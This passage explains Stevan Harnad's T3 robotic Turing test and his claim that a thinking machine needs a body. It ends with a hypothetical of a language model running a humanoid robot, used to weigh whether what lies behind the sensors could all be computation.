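To pass T3, a candidate must be able to do everything that people ordinarily do and connect all of it with what it says. Harnad gives examples that sound easy, such as going outside and saying whether the moon is visible, crossing a cluttered room, and learning to use an unfamiliar tool by trying it out.

Harnad thinks the real challenge is to build a machine like this, not a better talker. In 2001 he called the robots of the time "toys", meaning that they modelled only a fragment of what people can do. By that standard, a robot that could do only a fixed list of tasks would still be a toy, however well it did them.

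Suppose engineers let a language model control a physical humanoid robot. The result would be almost exactly the machine Harnad asked about, a computer that does the thinking, with sensors and motors attached. He would not accept a simulated humanoid, just as he would not say that a simulated aeroplane flies. If engineers improved the robot until it passed T3, his argument that a body is necessary would still stand, but he would be wrong to expect that the processing behind the sensors could not all be computation.
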